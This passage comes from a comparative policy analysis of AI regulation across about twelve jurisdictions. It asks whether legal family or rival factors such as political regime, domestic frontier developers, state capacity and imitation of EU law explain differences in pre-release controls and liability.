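If legal family made no difference, the common-law group would include at least one such jurisdiction by chance 97% of the time. The result would fit the prediction better if American and Indian courts eventually treated stand-alone apps as products. Each group would then have three such jurisdictions, but even then the p-value would be 0.72, which does not support the prediction.

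The United States has far more AI lawsuits than the other countries, with dozens of injury claims against OpenAI alone, though the liability scale doesn't measure the number of lawsuits. But the other five common-law countries, Britain, Canada, Australia, India and Singapore, have inherited much the same tradition, and people there haven't sued AI developers nearly as often.

The prediction also treats prior control and liability as substitutes. Ten of the twelve jurisdictions have a reasonably clear liability rule for Ana's app. Of those ten, she can win without proving fault in one of the three at step 3 or higher and in three of the seven at step 0. These numbers are too small to establish much, but they show no sign of a trade-off. They also weaken the earlier impression, from comparing the EU with Britain, India and two Canadian provinces, that prior control and liability tend to rise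 together.

### What existing datasets can add

No published study appears to have tested statistically whether legal origin predicts AI rules across many countries. Two comparisons of AI law come closest to providing the data for such a test.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* coded five early laws and bills on eleven features, drawing on interviews with regulators and independent experts. It rated the EU's AI Act and Canada's abandoned bill "high" on requirements before release and "medium" on remedies afterwards. China's rules for generative AI scored "high" on both. For the other two, it gave descriptions instead of ratings, noting that President Biden's 2023 order required safety tests of the most powerful models before deployment and that Brazil's bill leaned towards prevention.

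Canada's match with the EU is awkward for the legal-family prediction, because a mostly common-law country had drafted something close to the leading civil-law model. But the taxonomy can't provide a fair test, because it excluded by design countries that had only principles or voluntary guidance. That removed Britain, Japan and Singapore, which are needed to show whether one family regulates less often.

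Its "ex post" rating also differs from the liability scale, since China's "high" refers to duties such as monitoring for misuse, not compensation for victims. Some of the coding is debatable too. According to one entry, the AI Act doesn't explicitly mention third-party audits, but another entry quotes the Act's rules on audits by notified bodies.

Prabhakar and colleagues designed a more careful method for comparing the EU and seven countries. An evaluator first fixes a cut-off date and a list of official documents, then scores the documents from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision) on detailed questions grouped under 25 criteria. Each score must cite a specific provision. If the evaluator can't find out whether a provision exists, they leave the question unscored instead of giving it a 1.

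The paper mainly proposes a scoring method and leaves full scoring to future work. In its one worked example, on legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5 and Singapore's main framework 2. Civil-law jurisdictions seem to score higher here, but the example omits Japan, a civil-law country whose AI law has no penalties for private firms. The method also excludes state and provincial law unless the evaluator says otherwise, so California's law wouldn't count toward the US score.

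A larger test may be possible. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries and jurisdictions with 38 indicators. That sample is large enough to control for income, as La Porta and colleagues did with entry rules. The index mixes policies with evidence about how governments carry them out and how active civil society is, so researchers would first have to separate out the binding pre-release duties. They would also have to decide how to treat the EU, whose members would otherwise make up a large share of the sample.

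### Rival explanations

The most informative comparisons are between cases that are alike in most ways but have different rules.

| Comparison | What is similar | Main difference | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Taiwan | German-style private law | Political regime | 5 and 0 |
| South Korea and Japan | German-style law, democracy, wealth and industrial aims | How much they borrowed from the EU | 3 and 0 |
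| Canada's 2022 bill and British policy | Mainly common law, parliamentary government | How much they borrowed from the EU | About 3 if passed, and 0 |
| Driverless taxis and chatbots in California | The legal system and the government | Type of risk | 5 and 2 |

Type of risk explains differences within a country much better than legal family does, because a country's legal family doesn't change from one product to the next. California requires permits for driverless taxis but only disclosure for frontier models. Type of risk is less helpful for explaining why countries treat the same product differently. OpenAI offers the same models in Japan and South Korea, but only South Korea imposes binding duties on the most capable ones. The two governments may judge the same risk differently, but type of risk wouldn't explain why.

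The contrast with Taiwan suggests that political regime best explains China's approach. But less liberal governments don't always license AI. In Singapore, for example, developers don't need permission to release a chatbot, even though one party has governed since 1959 and ministers can order people to correct online falsehoods. Regime also doesn't explain the difference between Japan and South Korea, since both are democracies.

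The presence of frontier developers fits surprisingly many cases. The EU, China, South Korea and the United States all have important model developers, and all are at step 2 or higher. Brazil, Taiwan, Australia and Singapore have much smaller industries and are at step 0. A government with no large domestic developers has fewer companies to regulate and may doubt that foreign ones would comply.

The presence of developers can also lead governments to favor weaker rules. France and Germany opposed strict duties for models partly to protect Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has no binding rules for frontier models. The number of developers may therefore predict whether a government pays attention to frontier AI, but not what it decides. This number is also hard to separate from economic size, because the places with the most developers are mostly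 large economies.

State capacity, a government's ability to staff and run a system of checks, does not explain strict rules well. Singapore, Japan, Britain and Australia all have capable administrations, yet all are at 0. Singapore even has AI Verify, an official toolkit for testing AI systems, but using it is voluntary.

Capacity matters more for when rules take effect. The EU postponed its high-risk duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to *Brazil’s AI Act*, by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, only Brazil's executive branch can propose new administrative structures, so the government had to send Congress a separate bill in December 2025 to create the oversight system. The Chamber has to combine it with the AI bill before or during its vote.

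**Imitation of EU law** is the rival explanation that most directly challenges legal family, because governments in both families have done it. Anu Bradford, one of the researchers who compared property and antitrust law, calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". Brazil's bill and South Korea's Act both drew on the EU's approach. So did Canada's bill and Australia's 2024 proposal, although both countries are mainly common-law. CADE notes that the Australian proposal also borrowed from the Canadian one. Canada and Australia would have been unlikely to imitate the EU if legal family strongly limited what governments were willing to consider.

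But imitation predicts what countries draft much better than what they enact. Of those four proposals, only South Korea's is in force. Canada's lapsed, Australia's government abandoned its plan, and Brazil's is pending in the Chamber of Deputies. Domestic politics also changed the Brazilian text. Data Privacy Brasil's *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil* reports that the senator in charge softened the duties for high-risk systems in November 2024 and removed some protections for workers after requests from the national industry confederation.

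The one successful imitator has a civil-law system, and both common-law attempts failed. This is consistent with legal origins theory, but four cases are very few, and both failures have more immediate causes. Canada's bill died when Trudeau resigned and Parliament's session ended. Australia's government changed course after deciding that existing laws were enough for now, though that decision does resemble the lighter style that La Porta and colleagues associate with common law.

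Imitation of the EU does not explain some other cases. China built its filing system on its own internet rules, and California's threshold for frontier models follows Biden's executive order. Japan and Taiwan could have copied the EU's duties, as South Korea did, but chose not to.

The EU and China, the most often cited examples of civil-law regulation, are the least useful cases for choosing between these explanations because several explanations fit each case equally well. South Korea and Japan provide a better test because they have much more in common, including their legal family and political regime, so neither of those factors explains why only one of them regulates frontier models.
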